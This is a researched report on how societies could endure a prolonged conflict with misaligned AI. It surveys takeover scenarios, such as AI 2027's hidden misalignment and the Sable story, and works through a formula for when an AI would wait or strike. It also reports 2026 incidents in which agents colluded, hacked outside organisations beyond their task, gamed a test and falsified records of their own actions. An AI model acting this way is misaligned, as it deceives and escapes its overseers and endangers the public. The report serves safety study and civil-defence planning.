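# Preparing Societies to Endure a Prolonged Conflict with Misaligned AI

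## What is meant by a prolonged conflict with misaligned AI?

A prolonged conflict with misaligned AI is a struggle between people and AI systems that lasts for months or years while its outcome remains undecided. No such conflict has taken place. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of the catastrophes that writers in this field describe end quickly, either because the AI systems win or because somebody shuts them down. A long struggle raises different problems, because people would need food, medicine, electricity and a working government throughout, perhaps while the computer networks that these depend on were unsafe to use.

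### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals can arise without anyone writing them into the system, because developers train AI systems instead of spelling out their behaviour line by line. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the system according to how well it scores, and nobody can fully predict what it will learn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.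 Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent in a computer game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. As in these two cases, a dangerous misaligned system need not be malicious.

A misaligned AI system can still be under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, noting that developers who fail to give a system the right goals may still keep it in check with enough safety measures. A rogue AI is a misaligned system that operates outside anyone's control. In this report, the term covers systems ranging from a program that can do little more than resist shutdown to a capable system deep inside a country's infrastructure.

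In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control, the broader situation, as one in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control", as the 2026 glossary still does. The newer wording is more useful here because it separates disasters that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are irreversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a whole scheme on this distinction. Governments need response plans for cases where recovery is extremely costly, but no such plan helps where recovery is impossible, so the useful work for those cases has to be done beforehand. For example, fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that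 no software can bypass might move a scenario from impossible to extremely costly. A prolonged conflict belongs in the extremely costly category, or at least nobody living through it could yet show that recovery was impossible.

Other writers use "loss of control" more loosely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) counts a temporary loss of control as well as a permanent one, and Uuk and colleagues set the threshold at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that the literature rarely defines control, and propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that reading, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of it. The 2026 definition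 applies in what follows, but a society could still lose control of its food supply in this way long before it lost the conflict.

An AI takeover goes further than loss of control, because misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. Many accounts of how this could happen depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder can defeat all opposition. A rogue AI without such a lead may be unable to win but still be very hard to remove.

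### Three conditions

A conflict counts as prolonged here if neither the AI systems nor people lose quickly and what people do still affects the result.

The requirement that the AI systems survive the opening phase excludes incidents that a developer can end inside a single data centre. Systems can meet this requirement without being superhuman. Gruetzemacher describes a population of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. As a group, they are difficult to eradicate because they are widespread and adapt.

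A prolonged conflict also requires people to be strong enough to keep resisting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein limits the question of war to a wide middle range of AI power. Systems much weaker than people would pose little risk, and a strategic contest with dramatically stronger systems would be no more meaningful than one between ants and a person who steps on their anthill. Within the middle range, Goldstein counts as war any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal. The AI side could be one powerful agent, a swarm of identical ones or an organised group, and it would not need a government, since guerrilla and civil wars do not require one. Prolonged conflict is somewhat broader than Goldstein's definition of war. It includes, for example, a campaign of sabotage that killed few people directly but kept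 payments and electricity unreliable for a year.

In a prolonged conflict, human action must also still be able to affect the outcome. A few survivors hiding in a world already run by AI systems might hold out for decades, but the conflict would already be decided. Preparation is worthwhile under the same condition. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a forum post, argues that preparing makes most sense for "messy middle" scenarios, because it cannot help if everyone dies and is hardly needed if life goes on as normal. Researchers dispute whether such a middle would last. Gruetzemacher allows that emergency measures might hold off defeat for a time without ending the AI's efforts, and notes that people often dismiss this case as unrealistic because they think humans would have no chance against a superintelligent system.

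A sudden takeover is one of three related scenarios that fall outside the definition. People lose before they can organise a defence, so food stocks and trained volunteers do not affect who wins.

A gradual handover of power to AI systems may take many years, but it is not a conflict, because nobody fights it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, argue that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences as AI systems take over more of their work, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Bengio and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as passive loss of control, and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Passive loss of control could still leave a population badly placed in a later conflict if people had forgotten how to run their own infrastructure.

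A war between states that use AI is also different, because each side has a human government that controls its AI weapons and can negotiate, surrender or be voted out. The difference may be hard to see at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. These are the judgements of a few dozen players in an invented crisis, but they suggest that a country could spend the first days of a conflict with AI preparing to fight the wrong enemy.

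### Four tasks

Preventing the conflict means building AI systems with acceptable goals, or keeping systems with bad goals under control. Containing a rogue AI means cutting it off from the computers, networks or power it needs. Enduring the conflict means keeping people alive, governed and willing to cooperate while the outcome is still undecided. Recovering means restoring what the conflict damaged.

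An AI may survive containment, so Gruetzemacher adds neutralisation, which means removing the contained AI so that it does not return when services are restored. He imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. The system reassembles itself once reports show that the emergency measures are easing. Lifting those measures too early would expose people to the same threat again.

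Much of the hardship in a long conflict could thus come from the defence itself. The measures Gruetzemacher describes become more drastic as the danger grows. Mild ones are confined to a single facility. Stronger ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most drastic shut down power and production over wide areas, likely affecting billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Neutralising the AI may take a long time, and the damage grows for as long as the shutdown lasts. Gruetzemacher also concludes that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one if they expect their population to cope. Containment may therefore depend on a society's endurance, even though endurance does not directly defeat an AI system.

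*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* expresses the relation between prevention and resilience in symbols. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids every existential endpoint, a category that includes extinction. Prevention lowers *p* and resilience raises *Q*. It follows that the probability of a catastrophe that ends in one of those endpoints is

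*p* × (1 − *Q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *Q* is 50%. The product *p* × (1 − *Q*) is then 5%. Halving *p* reduces it to 2.5%, and so does raising *Q* to 75%. The formula does not show which is easier, and the two quantities may not be independent. Gruetzemacher suggests that a resilient society could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, in which case resilience would also lower *p*, but this is a guess about how a future system would weigh its chances.

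The following sections focus on enduring such a conflict. They cover prevention, containment and recovery where these affect how long people must hold out and under what conditions.

### Resilience, civil defence and total defence

Resilience is the ability of a society to keep essential functions going under attack or disruption and to recover afterwards. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly wider definition and sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to future ones. In a cyberattack, for example, a second identity check at login makes a break-in less likely. If attackers get in anyway, operators can isolate the infected part of the network while backup equipment carries on the critical work, and later rebuild from offline copies. What operators learn from reporting the incident helps them against the next attack. In a conflict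 lasting many months, these stages would overlap because repairs would have to begin while the attacks continued. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harm from AI.

Civil defence is the organised part of this effort that protects civilians and keeps essential services running in war or disaster. Examples include air-raid shelters and evacuation schemes.

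Total defence extends the idea to a national system in which the armed forces, public bodies, firms and households all have wartime duties. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* traces it to Northern and Eastern Europe and cites NATO's description of it as an official government strategy with a "whole-of-society approach" to protecting the nation. Brookings is concerned with hostile states, while RAND applies the analogy to AI. RAND argues that individuals, firms and local authorities can strengthen a country's resilience against AI risk, as they did in earlier civil defence and in preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001.

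### Why the question arises now

Rogue AI was purely theoretical until 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that if companies hand AI research over to AI agents, misaligned agents could influence the training of their successors, so that each generation passes its misalignment on to a more capable one.

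The formal evidence is weaker than such warnings might suggest. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that loss of control would require, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. Their assessment covers systems up to mid-2025, so it excludes the break-outs of 2026.

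Gruetzemacher finds that safety research deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and he attributes the neglect of what comes after to an assumption that a real loss of control would be unmanageable. The response frameworks he lists date from 2025 and 2026 and deal mainly with the readiness of organisations and governments. The second half of the RAND exercise is set about a week after the attack begins, when players learn that rogue AI agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan, all of which would have to exist before the crisis.

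Goldstein presents his paper as the first careful analysis of war between AI and humanity, and it mainly examines why such a war might start. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for stronger civil defence in the United States and gives farmers, teachers and heads of household a role in preparing for AI dangers. There are also informal pieces, such as the forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, which imagines people at war with a network of secretly copied AI agents. Most of this work treats how a population would endure months or years of conflict as a side issue. The evidence on endurance comes mainly from past disasters and wars, where the danger was a natural hazard or a human enemy.

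## Would such a conflict last, or would it be over at once?

Many of the people who worry most about misaligned AI expect humans to lose within days or hours, before anyone can organise a defence. If they are right, preparing to endure a long conflict would be futile.

### The case for a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write about artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms every person at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports that they compare humanity's position to early nineteenth-century cavalry fighting a present-day army. Speed would account for some of the gap. Switches in a computer chip flip far faster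 than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. A superintelligence could also copy itself in minutes, and it might find weapons in areas of science that people do not yet understand. In the online *Resources for Chapter 6* ("We'd Lose"), they warn against relying on attempts to counter, contain or keep up with such systems.

MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to systems that surpass people in economic, scientific and military capacities. That would leave little room for the wide middle range of AI power in which Goldstein thinks a war could take place. People might be able to resist such systems only briefly. The systems would not have to be hostile to kill people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend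 to die as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable. It steals its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus notes that the plague in this story lasts for years and that nobody suspects an AI. So even in a story about certain defeat, ordinary people live through a long emergency, but they cannot fight the AI because they do not know it is responsible.

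Holden Karnofsky argues on the blog Cold Takes that AI systems could win through numbers alone, without being superhuman. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Assuming the first AI with human-level skills arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that its developer could run several hundred million copies of it for a year on the computing power used to train it. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and soon number in the billions.

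Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers if the danger became obvious, so the AI systems would behave well and wait for a chance to act together, much as a discontented population avoids doomed local revolts before a revolution. They would also need at least one headquarters safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or they might use a company's own servers while faking evidence of normal work. This argument is more about who would win than how fast. But Karnofsky imagines a headquarters with enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Such a standoff could last a long time.

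The most detailed account of a sudden end is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI, Agent-4, that hides its misalignment. Researchers find worrying signs, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could still "pull the plug". It spends the next two years gaining officials' trust and directing the construction of factories that produce a million robots a month by late 2028. In 2029 Agent-5 and its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart merge their interests in a joint successor, Consensus-1, which waits until nobody could stop it. In mid-2030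 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill survivors in bunkers and submarines.

The attack is sudden because the preparation is long. A simple rule, which is not in the scenario itself, shows why an AI might wait. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning if it strikes now and *p*₂ its chance after more preparation. Let *r* be the chance that people discover and disable it in the meantime. If the AI cares only about winning, it does better to wait when

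(1 − *r*) × *p*₂ > *p*₁.

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 60% chance of winning if it strikes now and a 95% chance if it first prepares undiscovered, but loses if it is discovered. If the risk of discovery is 10%, waiting gives it about an 86% chance of winning, so it waits. If the risk is 50%, waiting gives it less than a 48% chance, so it does better to strike now and accept a 40% chance of failure. A sudden end therefore requires an AI that is powerful and can also prepare with little risk of discovery until it has a decisive strategic advantage.

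The scenario is admittedly a guess. Its writers compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. Defenders of the sudden-end view take the comparison further, arguing that if people block one route, a superintelligence will find a better one, so defences against any particular attack prove little. This is the most serious objection to preparing at all. It is sound if the gap in ability between the AI and people is large enough, but it does not show that the gap will be that large when a conflict begins.

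### Buterin's reply and the dispute that followed

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He disputes its last step. In the scenario, the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, yet medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with such medicine would also have much better protection against disease.

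His biological argument concerns R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if this number falls below 1. Buterin guesses that filtering and disinfecting indoor air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, that quickly telling people they are infected could reduce it by a factor of 3, and that a general boost to the immune system could add a factor of 1.5. Together these give

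4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Together, the measures would cut a disease's R0 from 15, which is in the usual range for measles, to about 0.8, and the disease would die out. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment would also make it hard for a pathogen to spread unnoticed. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Buterin concedes that the measures do not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules.

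Buterin argues that defenders have the long-run advantage in hacking. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage at first, but software developers with similar tools can find the bugs before releasing their code. To resist persuasion, he proposes that people use AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. An official facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly less capable AI analyst. Not everyone would need such a system in time, because a fairly small number of politicians, civil servants and company staff make the scenario's crucial decisions.

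All this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to resist. Even then, Buterin says a full biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous, and he does not claim that people would win cleanly. He argues that a high chance of failing even partially could deter an AI that already holds a strong position. If deterrence failed, the result would look much like a prolonged conflict.

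Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one, but objected that nobody would be in a position to prepare. By 2028 OpenBrain would have absorbed or outcompeted its American rivals, so the only systems able to build such defences would be misaligned themselves. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, likewise argued that if air filters or secure software would hinder a takeover, the AI systems could fail to produce them, or produce poor versions. Demski thought that Buterin's view required power to be spread among many more independent actors, and that even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

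Tom Davidson, another participant, doubted that AI systems could hold back so easily. Employees could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and human experts for their own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could also list many governance reforms that OpenAI has not made, but the public does not treat the omissions as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what the company should do. Employees would disagree in the same way about a suspicious AI. Davidson's check is feasible, but it works only if someone has the authority to act on the result.

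In the thread, Yudkowsky asked where the system is that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why nobody built it beforehand, if defensive AI always keeps pace with dangerous AI. This is one example, and a defence that arrives late can still help in a conflict lasting years, though not in one lasting hours.

Kokotajlo also agreed that Buterin's measures could stop an attack that would otherwise decide everything at once, but he distinguished this from winning the war afterwards, which is much harder. Even if France protected its power grid and networks from superhuman hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories. But a country that survives the opening attack is in a prolonged conflict, even if its prospects are poor.

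He also said that real events would probably be less clean than the scenario, and that he could imagine "something more like a messy war" than a single decisive strike. The scenario's ending is tidy partly because the team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still thought humanity's position would be grim once the government and the developer trusted a misaligned superintelligence.

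### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Even if somebody had an aligned AI, it might lag behind the misaligned leader. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be too long, because the leader could think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, since both a takeover and the defences against it would require physical construction that takes years.

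They may disagree because they have different bottlenecks in mind. If production doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's output larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

*AI 2027* estimates that a fully automated robot economy would at first double in about a year. At that rate, a side with a six-month lead would have an economy about 1.4 times the size of its rival's, a gap that a defender might survive. It also estimates that doubling times could eventually fall to a few weeks. If the doubling time were four weeks, the same lead would make the economy about 90 times the size of its rival's. Research moves even faster in the scenario. By September 2027, OpenBrain's systems make a year's progress in AI methods every week, so six months at that pace would amount to 26 years of progress. Davidson's view is more convincing if factories and weapons decide the conflict, and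 Kokotajlo's if new ideas do.

The assumption that one company will dominate has also weakened since 2025. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, begins from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. Kokotajlo had written that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely because the extra work of aligning a system would put a company more than three months behind.

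### What the theory of war implies about length

Even two sides with incompatible goals usually have a reason not to fight. Goldstein explains this with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. In the model, people and an AI dispute resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. The AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole, so some peaceful division is better for both. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

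In the model, war occurs when such a deal fails, and one cause of failure is bad information. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein argues that such disagreement is especially likely with AI because test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and leaders who regard AI as a mere tool may treat their own victory as certain.

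A deal can also fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. If the AI is growing stronger, it could demand better terms later, so people have a reason to attack early and the AI has a reason to expect this. Some possible compromises would make the problem worse because they would themselves shift the balance of power. Installing an off-switch would weaken the AI, and letting it improve itself would strengthen it.

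Goldstein's third concern is escalation. Human enemies sometimes keep a war limited by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, so holding back makes sense only if each side expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

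Goldstein uses the model to ask whether a war would begin, so applying it to how long one would last is an inference. In a war between states, battles can reveal who is stronger and so make a settlement easier. But destroying a data centre might reveal little about how many copies of an AI remain, or how much it has improved since the last fight. Without trust, neither side would have much reason to accept a ceasefire, and without obvious boundaries they would struggle to agree where to stop. The war would then continue until one side could no longer fight, which could take years between roughly equal opponents but very little time between unequal ones. The model therefore mainly suggests that negotiation is unlikely to end a war early, and gives no general reason to expect a long one.

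People discussing Kokotajlo's post disagreed about whether deals are possible. Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or verify that it was genuine, because any tools it supplied for checking would be compromised. Davidson thought people might be better placed than rival AI systems to make deals, since people can rely on legal institutions, while an AI plotting a takeover is already breaking the law. One AI faction might then accept an offer and expose the others. Lukas Finnveden supported making such offers, but thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

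### Surviving is different from holding out

Some evidence that seems to favour a long conflict concerns a different question, whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, lead author of a 2025 RAND report on that question, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would not be easy. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the RAND researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult. They judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause it and considered pandemics a bigger threat. The finding counts against the easy extermination at the end of *AI 2027*. It does not show that people could keep fighting, because an AI can defeat a society without killing all its members.

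Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if AI took over. Greenblatt guesses that there would be a 25% chance of extinction, and he expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases. Expected deaths therefore come to about half of everyone alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

The largest part of the estimate comes from what happens after the AI systems win. They might expand industry so far that the Earth became uninhabitable, unless they cared at least slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take little effort, probably delaying the expansion by less than a month, and puts the chance that the AI systems would care a little at about 85%. One reader replied that they would put it at 10 to 15% at most. The estimated number of survivors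 therefore depends heavily on a guess about the AI systems' motives and very little on the strength of human defences.

Survivors of this kind would not be in a prolonged conflict, because the outcome would already be settled. But a country could lose millions of people and still have a functioning government, an army and a realistic chance of recovery, so the number of people alive is a poor measure of whether the outcome is still open.

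Greenblatt also considers deaths during the takeover itself, which are more relevant here. He expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of the population, because they would find it harder to win by other means. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people. So if the AI systems were weak enough for people to have a chance of resisting, the fighting could also be deadlier.

### Conditions that favour a long conflict

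None of these writers gives a probability for a long conflict. Judging by their arguments, a modest gap in ability between AI and humans is one thing that would make it more likely. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a moderately superhuman system might still find it very hard to invent something like self-replicating factories. Such a system could do enormous harm without being able to finish the war. If MIRI is right that AI will pass through this range quickly, a long conflict could happen only if it began during that short period or if people stopped the AI from improving further.

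An AI that depends on human-run industry has reason to avoid a quick, destructive victory, because it needs people to operate power stations, make chips and repair machines. In the bargaining model, a war would then destroy much of what the AI wants, so *d* is large and there is more room for a deal. If no deal holds, the AI might prefer threats and selective sabotage to mass killing. People would have a similar problem, since they could not cut off the AI's electricity without cutting off their own. In *AI 2027*, people do not realise they are obsolete until late 2029, after robot factories have spread around the world.

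Capable AI systems on the human side would make a long defence much more plausible. Kraus suggests that billions of competent AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appeared, and that they might not side with it even if they were imperfectly aligned. Finnveden worried that systems from different developers might all turn out misaligned and join forces against people. The number of rival AI systems therefore matters less than whether any are trustworthy, and whether people can establish this before they need their help.

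Early detection helps only if people act on it. Kraus proposes using cheap, fast language models to check an AI's memory, messages and other output for signs of malice. In *AI 2027*, researchers have comparable evidence against Agent-4, but their company carries on anyway. Kraus finds it hard to believe that a whole society would be so complacent. People may also fail to recognize an AI's actions. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for an AI's cyberattacks. In 2026, people did trace several real break-ins to AI agents, though others may have gone unnoticed. A long conflict is more likely if people discover a rogue AI after it has spread but before it has a decisive lead.

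Finally, an AI might have to act before it is ready. Under the rule above, waiting becomes less attractive as the AI's risk of being discovered, or of being replaced by a newer model with different goals, rises. Better monitoring could thus reduce the chance of a sudden defeat while making a premature attack more likely. People might stop such an attack quickly, or they might face a damaged but surviving opponent.

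So far, misaligned systems have not waited to act until they could win, as the argument for a sudden end assumes they would. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some agents have already acted maliciously on their own. They did so long before they had any prospect of winning a war. More capable systems may learn to wait, and a system that is already waiting would not appear among the known incidents.

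## What could a long conflict look like, and what would it do to daily life?

A long conflict could take at least four forms, and one could turn into another. Rogue AI agents might be too weak to win but too widespread to remove. Authorities might shut down services to contain an AI, restore them, and find that it comes back. An AI might hold industry or territory and fight openly. Or some governments and armed groups might side with an AI. Nobody has seen any of these happen, so most claims about how civilians would fare are inferences from scenarios and from a few incidents in 2026.

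### Weak agents that nobody can fully clear out

Well before the break-ins of 2026, researchers described rogue agents that spread from computer to computer. In 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a threat model (an account of how a harm might come about) for rogue replication. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites their work as an example of scenarios in which an AI copies itself over the internet onto computers around the world and coordinates the copies.

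METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) looked for early signs of this in the most capable agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were then using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission, but that they lacked the means to make such deployments robust against shutdown.

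80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards agents for using any means they can find to convince people that they have solved a problem. An agent might therefore take extra computing power just to finish its assigned work, or to fake having finished it.

Whether such an episode lasts an afternoon or a year depends on how hard the AI is to shut down. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A weak system with no foothold is a nuisance. A highly capable system that has just escaped is dangerous, but for a short time it still depends on computers that people can identify. The swarm of modestly capable agents mentioned earlier is hard to remove because it has already spread throughout infrastructure.

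A swarm's abilities might also stay modest for some time. In *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, the rogue agents decide that designing a more capable successor is too risky, so they flee and spread instead. To ensure the successor shared their goals, they would first have to solve the alignment problem in secret. If real agents reasoned this way, people could face opponents of roughly human ability for as long as the alignment problem remained hard.

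For civilians, this course might feel like an unending crime wave. Even an attack on office software can interrupt physical supplies. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined oil products in the United States. The attack affected accounting and billing and disrupted the flow of fuel to the East Coast. The company may not have planned adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand.

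A swarm could cause many such failures at once. The United States usually copes with a disaster by sending crews and supplies from unaffected regions, and Small Wars Journal warns that simultaneous crises would stretch this help thin. Most people could probably still work and eat on most days. But wages might arrive late, a pharmacy might be unable to find a prescription in its system, and nobody would know whether the latest failure was an attack or an ordinary fault.

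### The nearest observed cases

The best-documented incident of rogue behaviour by AI agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

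The hundreds of agents that attacked the outside company seem to have done so more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for obtaining the code improperly, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

The agents' cheating was also well organised. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that agents had made small falsifications to the record of their own actions.

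Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after that, but METR did not investigate this. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

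A smaller incident in Australia shows how late a government may learn of a break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

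The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The email came almost twelve weeks after the break-in. An agent trying to spread could have used that time to do so.

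These incidents are very far from a war. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and the agent in June was seeking data for a research task. There is no sign that any of them sought to overthrow human control or survive indefinitely, and they did not cut off anyone's power, food or medical care. The incidents do show that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission, and that the people responsible may not notice for weeks. Small Wars Journal reports that after the July attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three similar cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations.

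### Shutdown, restoration and return

If agents became both persistent and dangerous, authorities would have to start switching off infrastructure. The increasingly drastic measures Gruetzemacher describes fall into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they restrict.

| Class | What the authorities restrict | Likely effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre, with closer monitoring elsewhere | Small, unless people depend on a service that runs there |
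| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Failed payments and communications; after some days, broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, likely for billions of people |

The boundaries between classes are vague, and the jump from Class 0 to Class 1 could be sudden. An AI that has escaped from one data centre has probably reached many more than two or three. Authorities may also not know which machines it is using, so they might have to cut off whole regions.

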